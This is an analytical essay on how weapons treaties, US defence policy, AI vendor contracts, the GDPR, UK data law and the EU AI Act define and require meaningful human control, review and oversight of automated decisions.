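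In a 2016 briefing, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained why human control had to be "meaningful". They argued that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. But in their view, someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts her, without knowing what is happening, doesn't meaningfully control the weapon. They asked for predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability. Their standard includes both responsibility and control, though most of it concerns control.

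Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. For a machine, this becomes two conditions:

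- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the environment it works in.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the system's conduct to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understood what it could do and that others might rightly hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a human step, or even that a person be able to intervene. A weapon could be under meaningful human control in this sense with nobody watching it, and could lack such control even if an operator approved every shot.

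### The Phalanx under both conditions

The Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, shows how the conditions work. Suppose the ship is under attack, alone on the open ocean, and the commander wants the gun to shoot only at missiles. The gun responds to cues such as an object's speed and heading on radar, and almost anything closing fast on the ship there is a missile. The gun's behavior therefore follows the commander's reasons, so it meets the tracking condition.

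Suppose the same ship is in a busy strait, with friendly aircraft returning to it at speed. The commander has an overwhelming reason not to shoot at them, but the gun does not respond to that reason, because a friendly aircraft can look much like a threat on the measurements the gun uses. The gun now fails tracking, though none of its components has changed. The crew could restore tracking by keeping friendly aircraft out of the gun's line of fire or by leaving automatic mode off. Tracking therefore depends on the gun, its crew and its surroundings together, so nobody could certify it once at the factory.

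Tracing depends on what people knew. The operator meets the condition if he understands what automatic mode will fire at and knows that he will have to answer for switching it on. If he and the commander both wrongly believe that the gun recognises friendly aircraft, neither of them meets it. An engineer at the manufacturer might still meet it, since the definition accepts anyone in the chain of design and use. That seems too generous, because the engineer understood the gun but didn't know where the ship was and couldn't have intervened that night.

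The use of a weapon can also satisfy one condition without the other. A well-informed crew that recklessly switches on the gun in the strait satisfies tracing but not tracking. A future gun with a learned targeting system would satisfy tracking but not tracing if it could tell friend from enemy almost perfectly but nobody understood when it would fail.

By this definition, the US directive is closer to meaningful human control than the public argument suggests. Its rules on realistic testing and on keeping engagements within the commander's limits support tracking, and its rules on training and clear interfaces support tracing. The directive is much further from meeting Article 36's original demand for control over each attack.

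### The American objection

The US government has resisted the phrase "human control" for years. Its diplomats have argued that control is the wrong requirement, since an operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve strikes by reflex, with little judgment. They have also argued that automation can carry out a commander's intention more faithfully than manual control, as when a guided missile hits the building she chose and a less accurate weapon would have hit the one next door.

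The objection campaigners have most needed to answer is that many existing weapons would fail the standard. Nobody can call back a shell, and many homing missiles finish their attack without further human input. In a 2015 primer on meaningful human control, Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued that a definition is probably too strict if it rules out weapons that armies have used lawfully for decades.

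This is a good argument against any version that requires a person to be able to intervene until impact. It is a much weaker argument against requiring tracking and tracing. An artillery shell meets both requirements, because it lands roughly where the gunner aims it and she knows what it will do. A homing missile fired at an aircraft that the pilot has identified mostly meets them too. A sea mine left in place for months does poorly, because the ships that pass over it change while its response to them stays the same, but that is a reasonable worry about a mine. Long use also doesn't settle whether a weapon is acceptable. Most states agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines, which armies had used for generations, although the United States did not join them.

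### Human judgment and control in the UN talks

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts tried to agree on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons, without settling whether the instrument would be binding.

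The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), proposes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and omits the word "meaningful". The phrase resembles the American "appropriate levels" but adds control. Campaigners noticed the omission, and a September 2026 side event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

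That draft set out how states should secure it. They should limit the types of target a weapon could engage autonomously, as well as the duration, area and number of engagements. They should prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. They should also ensure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or neutralise itself. The "and/or" means that a missile nobody can recall could comply by self-destructing. None of these measures required a person to approve each engagement, so even the stronger text mostly provided for what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight, in which people set the limits beforehand.

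The draft covered responsibility in a separate part. States, parties to a conflict and individuals would remain accountable at all times, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States would have to investigate possible violations of the law, a duty that the US directive leaves to other rules.

Some delegations gave the phrase "judgement and control" a specific meaning, which 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, traces to a proposal that Pakistan made in September 2025. Judgment meant deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Control meant being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. A commander who sees that a strike will be unlawful but cannot stop it lacks control,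 while an officer who clicks through a target list without making these assessments is not exercising judgment.

The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026, after removing much of this detail.

| | Draft of December 2025 | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Effects of an attack | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Provision deleted |
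| Number of autonomous engagements | States should limit it | Provision deleted |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Provision deleted |
| Responsibility | States and individuals remain accountable | Measures on responsibility and accountability remain |

Delegations fought over the reversed word order in the first row. The adjective in "human judgement and control" plausibly covers both nouns, while in "control and human judgement" it covers only the judgement. The countries defending the older phrase, among them Portugal and Pakistan, feared that the new order would allow a machine to do the controlling.

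According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting, American and Russian diplomats also struck out a provision that would have required humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Of the deletions, this one came closest to removing a true human step. The diplomats also removed the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable. References to traceability and explainability were cut too, which affects accountability because investigators need some record of how a weapon selected its target before they can decide who was at fault.

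한겨레21 reports the reasons states gave for wanting cuts. Russia, India and Israel said that terms like traceability were unclear, although a University of Nottingham representative supplied definitions the next day. Israel argued that the law requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm with the information available before an attack, but does not require them to foresee the weapon's effects. The United States called the clause on effects redundant because another clause already limited these weapons to lawful use. Türkiye said absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

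The American point about redundancy is the weakest of these. A duty to obey the law governs conduct, and investigators usually apply it after an attack, but a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate gives a commander something to check before launching one. Austria also pointed out that the clause had long been in the draft without any delegation objecting.

The remaining text can be read very loosely. In a United Nations transcript of the last day's session, Türkiye says it understands the references to control and human judgment to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct human control. Russia went further a week later, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It accepted that human control matters for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods, which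 would let almost any state say it has human control.

The report's definition of these weapons is stricter than the US directive's. It covers any combination of weapons and components that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating it. A drone that can attack by itself would therefore count regardless of its orders, whereas its category under the directive can change with its intended use. The two texts nearly agree on target groups, and the chair gave a similar example of a specific group, a particular formation.

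EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this broad definition may cause problems. An earlier draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the final version requires only that the components operate together. A sensor network that could feed data to an autonomous weapon might then count as part of it and need its own legal review. It is unclear whether the states intended this, but it would bring in some of the targeting software that the US directive leaves out.

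The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted stricter limits than even the summer draft offered. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, like tanks and warships. Its example of an object that is not military by nature is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon sent to hit the bus may arrive after the reason for hitting it has gone, which is a failure of tracking in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. A tank is much less likely to lose its military use.

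### The November 2026 review conference

The experts' report went to a conference of CCW members scheduled for November 16 to 20 in Geneva. Supporters of a treaty had reason for hope. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described a proposed mandate with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. In addition, 163 countries had voted on October 29 for a UN resolution on the subject.

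The conference's members decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled content or legal status, rather than to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the draft still included a promise to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the process non-committal, which seems fair because any member can still block a binding text.

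States therefore have no new international duty to keep autonomous weapons under human control. The existing law of war already holds people and states responsible for unlawful attacks. In the talks, states came much closer to agreeing on who is responsible for a weapon than on what control people must be able to exercise over it.

### The Senate's draft defence bill

The most detailed US proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. The committee approved the draft in June 2026. The Arms Control Association says its framework emphasises human judgment but largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and calls for the department to "maximize" their use.

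The draft bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but replaces the directive's "allow" with a requirement that the department "ensure personnel exercise" such judgment. A weapon designed to allow judgment would no longer be enough if its commander never thought about the attack. The bill does not specify when personnel must exercise that judgment or how much is appropriate.

It adds that commanders and operators must be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The phrase is odd because "exercise" normally goes with control or judgment, whereas a person can bear responsibility without having been able to do anything. It most naturally means that a human must have the final say and answer for the decision. But the clause doesn't identify that human, so an operator, a commander and a programme manager could each say that one of the others was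 responsible.

The more specific requirements mostly concern control.

| Provision in the Senate draft | What it mainly does |
|---|---|
| "Ultimate human responsibility" | Assigns responsibility, without naming a person |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Requires a human act, at no stated point |
| Supervision by human operators | Requires control |
| Methods for intervention or termination | Requires a power to intervene |
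| Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | Requires a power to take over |
| Adequate monitoring data for controllers | Supplies the information that control depends on |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Supplies the evidence that accountability depends on |
| Senior review of new autonomous weapons | Requires a human step before fielding |
| Ban on using AI or autonomy to decide a nuclear launch | Leaves that decision to a human |

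The targeting records would give investigators roughly the traceability that the UN experts dropped. The committee would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, so the department could learn from incidents in which nobody was hurt.

The clause on intervention or termination could have the largest effect on weapons design. If it applies throughout an attack, it raises the same doubt as the directive about missiles that nobody can recall after launch. The department could not resolve that doubt by rewriting the clause itself, however, because the clause would be in a statute.

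Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, contributed the provision on ultimate responsibility. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), it would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and so effectively override President Trump's order to rewrite the directive. That overstates what the listed clauses do. For non-nuclear weapons, they require that a human be able to supervise and stop an attack, so a weapon could meet all of them while choosing its own targets and firing without human approval unless someone stopped it.

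The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly himself voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran. Congress had not finished the bill by early December, so none of these clauses was yet law. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026) described lawmakers still weighing what to add.

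### Contract terms for AI models

A company that supplies an AI model can also try to require human control in its contract. Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed such terms in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, by which it meant weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop.

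Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on February 26. He said that current AI models were not reliable enough to run such weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk, though he did not object to the weapons in principle and thought they might be critical to national defence. He also argued that they would need proper oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist, and said that Anthropic had offered to help the department with research on reliability.

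The Pentagon wanted the right to make "any lawful use" of the models it bought. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. This position has some merit, because elected governments are supposed to decide how a country fights, and a commander cannot plan around a supplier who might object halfway through an operation. But if the department had no such use in mind, the restriction would have made little difference at the time. The department and Anthropic disagreed mainly about who should be able to change the rule later. The department went on to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

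OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Amodei's statement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapons. That principle concerns accountability, and the Pentagon could accept it easily because its policy already held people responsible. The contract language OpenAI published also bars the department from using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

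The scope of OpenAI's bar therefore depends on what those other rules require, and DoD Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz imagines an uncrewed aircraft that hunts enemy bombers. Anthropic's term would keep Claude from choosing the aircraft's targets, no matter how many officials had approved the aircraft. Under "any lawful use", a model could choose them once the aircraft had passed the required reviews and the mission was lawful. OpenAI's bar would seem to allow this too, because the directive does not require a person to control each engagement after those approvals.

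The prohibition still covers some cases. Nuclear weapons are the clearest, because of the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop. The rules of engagement for an operation might also require an officer to approve each strike, and if those rules count as department policy, the model could not replace the officer. The prohibition might also apply if a commander used the model to run, without supervision, a weapon that is exempt from senior review only because operators supervise it.

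The hardest question is whether the department's "Governable" principle, which covers switching off systems that misbehave, counts as a requirement of human control. If it does, the bar covers weapons that nobody can stop and is fairly strong. Otherwise, the bar adds almost nothing to the directive for conventional weapons, except that OpenAI can complain under its contract when the department breaks its own rules. The word "independently" narrows the bar further, because a model that proposes targets to an officer is arguably not directing anything independently, even if she accepts every target.

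OpenAI also defended the agreement by saying that it would supply its models only through the cloud, with its own safety systems running, and not on the weapons themselves, where a fully autonomous weapon would probably need them. This technical limit does not depend on how anyone reads the directive, but it gives less protection against a weapon that stays in contact with a data centre and receives its targets from there. OpenAI also maintained that the contract held the department to the laws and policies in force when they signed it. If that is right, the rewrite of the directive that Trump ordered in June cannot weaken the contract's prohibition.

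The Senate bill could strengthen OpenAI's bar by giving it a definite law to refer to. If Congress required a method of intervention for every autonomous weapon, the law would plainly be one that "requires human control", at least in the sense that a person must be able to stop the weapon.

Even Anthropic's stricter term leaves out a large part of the risk, because it doesn't apply when a human approves the targets. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer mention speculation that Claude was involved, but also cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blames the military's Maven targeting system and the officials behind it. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound but was separated from it by 2016, and Baker says nobody had updated the database. A human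 reviewing the target with the same outdated record would have had no reason to reject it.

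## Rules that make human review a condition of a decision

Few of the weapons rules require a person to act before each attack. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes closer to requiring a person to take part in each decision about an individual, such as whether to lend them money. Under Article 22, a decision can be unlawful because no human took part in it.

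### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For example, the right could apply when a bank's software turns down an online loan application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) divided the provision into three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA.

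- **There is a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, but a refusal clearly counts.
- **It is based solely on automated processing.** Nobody at the bank looked at her application.
- **It has legal or similarly significant effects.** The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example.

When all three conditions hold, the refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies. Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, so the bank can breach it even if the applicant never objects.

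The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Under any exception, the applicant must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

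Article 22 therefore involves two human acts. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes them in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM is automated decision-making). "Human involvement" happens while the bank is making the decision, and if it is meaningful, the decision isn't solely automated. "Human intervention" happens after an automated decision, when the applicant asks for a person to review it.

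Article 22 does not always require a human in the loop, although Baum and Laux note that many people read it that way. A bank that can rely on an exception may refuse loans without a human in the loop, provided that someone will reconsider a refusal on request. In Baum and Laux's terms, that person's role is corrective. It doesn't fit neatly into their categories of timing, though, because the reviewer acts after the decision has taken effect but can still change it.

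These rules give the bank a reason to put a human in the process whether or not she improves the decision. If she counts as involved, the bank doesn't need an exception to Article 22, and the applicant loses the rights designed for automated decisions, such as the right to contest the result. The general duties to handle data fairly and accurately still apply, so *Humanwashing* goes too far in suggesting that such decisions have no GDPR protection.

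### When a reviewer counts

A literal reading of "solely" would let the bank avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "refuse" under each of the software's recommendations. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes automated processing as processing "carried out without human intervention", which doesn't rule out this workaround.

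In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them, the decisions are still solely automated. Human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

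Formal authority to override the system may not be enough. The ICO added in 2019 that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for using it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). It also said that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

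### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

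If the lender made the decision, as SCHUFA argued, OQ could not get a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't provide one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score. The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's position partly because of this gap in protection. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU considered this condition met because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases".

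Under the judgment, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 just by adding a nominal reviewer. If an employee reviews the score before the bank refuses an application but almost always follows it, the score itself is the decision, and Article 22 applies because no human took part in producing it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment this way. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner did too, and extended the reasoning to AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make.

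It is less clear how far the CJEU's reasoning applies when one organisation both produces the score and makes the decision. The CJEU was worried about a three-party case in which the lender lacked the information the applicant needed. A bank that builds its own scoring model can explain it, so that worry mostly disappears. But the bank's employee may have just as little influence over the result, and the words "draws strongly" also fit a score produced in-house. Extending the judgment to such a bank seems right, although the CJEU did not have to decide the point.

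A reviewer may agree with a score because they copied it or because they studied the file and reached the same conclusion. Suppose loan officers at one bank reject 97 of every 100 low-scoring applicants because they copy the score. Officers at another bank reject the same share after studying each file, because low scores are good predictors of who can't repay. Only the second bank's applicants have had a real review. The CJEU took the German court's finding as given and didn't examine how bank staff worked, so its judgment provides no way to tell the two banks apart. The judgment also doesn't specify how much reliance on a score counts as drawing on it "strongly".

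### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 5, 2026, replaced that version's Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

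The Act makes it law that token review doesn't count, but it doesn't define "meaningful" human involvement. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying whether particular kinds of case meet that test. A future government could use this power to tighten the test or to declare that a quick sign-off is enough.

UK law used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. Under the Act, organisations may now generally make such decisions if they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. Whether a person reviews an ordinary UK loan decision therefore usually determines which safeguards the bank must provide, but for a decision based on health records, it can still determine whether the decision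 is lawful.

The intelligence services have a weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what most organisations must do for human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer should:

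- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, before the organisation applies it to the person
- have the ability, discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision

A person should review every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as involvement either. The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in records before issuing a warning for lateness. This is an easy case, because anyone can understand a list of arrival times. A reviewer with the same authority might be unable to tell whether a risk score built from hundreds of variables was wrong.

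None of the criteria directly concerns workload. A loan officer with full authority, good training and access to every file could still be expected to clear sixty an hour. She would probably fail the last criterion, but nobody could tell that from the bank's organisation chart and training records. The guidance advises organisations to record how the human was involved, which helps only if the record includes what she looked at as well as her decision.

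The ICO consulted on the draft until May 29, 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The ICO plans to use the guidance in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

Many organisations seem to misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Many of the employers had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

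This casts doubt on some of the official figures. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a survey in which only 1 percent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO infers that true use is low because many systems keep a human involved. But if other organisations misunderstand their systems as the employers did, the survey partly measures how organisations label their systems. The assessment also reports that 84 percent of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, and 67 percent say they check them significantly. These are the organisations' own descriptions, and few of the checks may meet the legal test.

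### Proposed changes to Article 22

In the EU, Article 22 remains unchanged for now. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have replaced the prohibition with a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have clarified that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this would make automated decisions easier. The list largely matched the existing exceptions, so the larger practical change was probably to the meaning of "necessary" in the contract exception.

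The national governments appear to have dropped the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, no longer contained the changes. The Council agreed its final position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists several of the GDPR amendments in that position, and none concerns Article 22. The European Parliament still had no position in late October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), so the proposal could return when the institutions negotiate the final text.

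### Two people for a biometric match

The EU AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a station's cameras with a watchlist. Most of Article 14 is about people's ability to oversee a system and intervene, but Article 14(5) requires a human step. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as those that compare a traveller's face with their passport.

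The two-person requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These areas include many of the likely users, and a false match in them can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Other articles of the AI Act still prohibit a police force that benefits from the exception from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output. Whether review by one officer is enough to satisfy that rule again depends on what counts as "solely".

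Article 14 was due to apply to such systems from August 2026. The EU has since amended the AI Act, partly to extend that deadline. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June.

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether she makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches, and each reviewer working alone would wrongly confirm 200 of them. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer will confirm 20 percent of the 200 that the first confirmed, so 40 false matches get through.

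Now suppose that 100 of the false matches involve people who look so alike in poor footage that every reviewer confirms them. Each reviewer independently confirms one in nine of the other 900, which is another 100, so each still confirms 200 in total. Both reviewers confirm all 100 lookalikes and one in 81 of the rest, or about 11, so about 111 false matches get through.

| False matches confirmed, out of 1,000 | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
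|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| Every reviewer confirms the same 100 lookalikes | 200 | 111 | 101 |
| Identical errors | 200 | 200 | 200 |

More generally, if each reviewer misses a share *p* of the errors and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is what two independent reviewers would both miss, and the second is what their shared bias adds. In the lookalike case, *r* is about 0.44, and the second reviewer catches 89 errors instead of the 160 that an independent reviewer would catch. The 100 lookalikes will get through however many reviewers the deployer adds.

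Reviewers can share a bias because they had the same training or find the same groups of faces hard to tell apart. The system can also bias them. If two officers see the software's "94 percent match" before they look at the faces, the score may sway them both, even if they work in different rooms. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) requires two checks, but it doesn't clearly require the deployer to hide the score, or even the first officer's answer, from the second officer.

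A second reviewer also increases false overrides, meaning human reversals of correct outputs, because either reviewer can block a correct match. If each wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct matches and their errors are independent, together they will reject 9.75 percent. Reviewers who share a bias tend to reject the same matches, which reduces both the added false overrides and the benefit of a second reviewer.

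### Who answers for the review

These rules describe the human step in some detail but include little about who is responsible if someone does it badly. The preamble to the AI Act suggests that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. The logs would record that two officers confirmed a match, and perhaps how long each took. If both were wrong, Article 14(5) doesn't make either officer, or their superior, responsible for the mistake.

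The GDPR's accountability rule, Article 5(2), makes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, responsible for following the law's data protection principles and for being able to demonstrate that it does. A bank can meet much of this duty by showing that it used accurate data and gave a trained reviewer the authority to change the result. Whether the reviewer judged the application sensibly is mostly a matter for other law, such as the rules on lending and discrimination, or for the bank's own management.

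Ben Green, quoted in *Humanwashing*, argues that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". This could happen under Article 22 without anyone breaking the rule. Suppose a qualified loan officer reads the whole file, gives the score moderate weight and wrongly refuses the loan. Her involvement was meaningful, so Article 22 gives the applicant no right to contest the refusal. The bank can cite the officer's review, the officer can cite the score, and the scoring company can say, this time correctly, that the lender made the decision.

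## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: the ability to oversee and intervene

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a human step only for biometric matches, which two people must check. For all other high-risk systems, it requires that people be able to oversee the system and intervene, whether or not they do.

An AI system can be high-risk under either Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses, among them hiring, credit scoring, education and asylum. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices. It covers an AI system that is a product regulated by those laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The European Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) report in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Article 14 will apply to Annex III systems from December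 2, 2027, and to Annex I systems from August 2, 2028.

Suppose a software company, the provider, sells a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. A supermarket chain, the deployer, has the tool reject every application that scores below 40 and assigns a recruiter to oversee it.

### What the provider must make possible

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, Article 14(1) requires the system to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use.

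Under Article 14(2), the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The recruiter is therefore a last check, looking for harm as well as wrong scores. If the tool marks down applicants who took parental leave, it may violate their right to equal treatment even if its scores predict job performance well. The purpose also covers risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as an employer treating a score meant for sorting applications as a final decision.

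Article 14(3) lets the provider use one or both of two kinds of measure. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a 48-hour delay before the tool sends a rejection. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as rereading 20 rejected applications a day. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

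Article 14(4) then lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do:

- **Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies.** The recruiter might need to know that the tool reads foreign qualifications poorly.
- **Remain aware of automation bias,** particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for people to decide on.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** She needs to know whether a score of 40 means a 40 percent chance of doing well in the job or a place above 40 percent of the other applicants.
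- **Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output,** "in any particular situation".
- **Intervene or stop the system,** with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". When a hiring tool stops, the applications wait. Annex III also covers systems that help run electricity supplies, where an abrupt stop could itself cause a blackout.

The provider must do all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a regulator might accept less for a tool that just sorts applications for a person to read. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts twelve requirements in Article 14 and classifies eight of them as addressing risks specific to AI. It also finds that this article has the Act's highest concentration of requirements on the interaction between people and AI.

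### Oversight without approval

Each item on the list is an ability, and Article 14 doesn't require the recruiter to use any of them on a given application. If the tool rejects 900 people overnight and she looks at none of them, that alone doesn't breach Article 14. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is at a switch and not a gate. Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, likewise writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that a person must be able to override the system but need not be present. He is right that no one has to approve each decision, but he slightly understates the need for presence. If the tool sends its rejections within seconds, a recruiter who comes in at nine can't stop any of the night's letters, and it would be hard to call her oversight effective unless she could still reverse the rejections.

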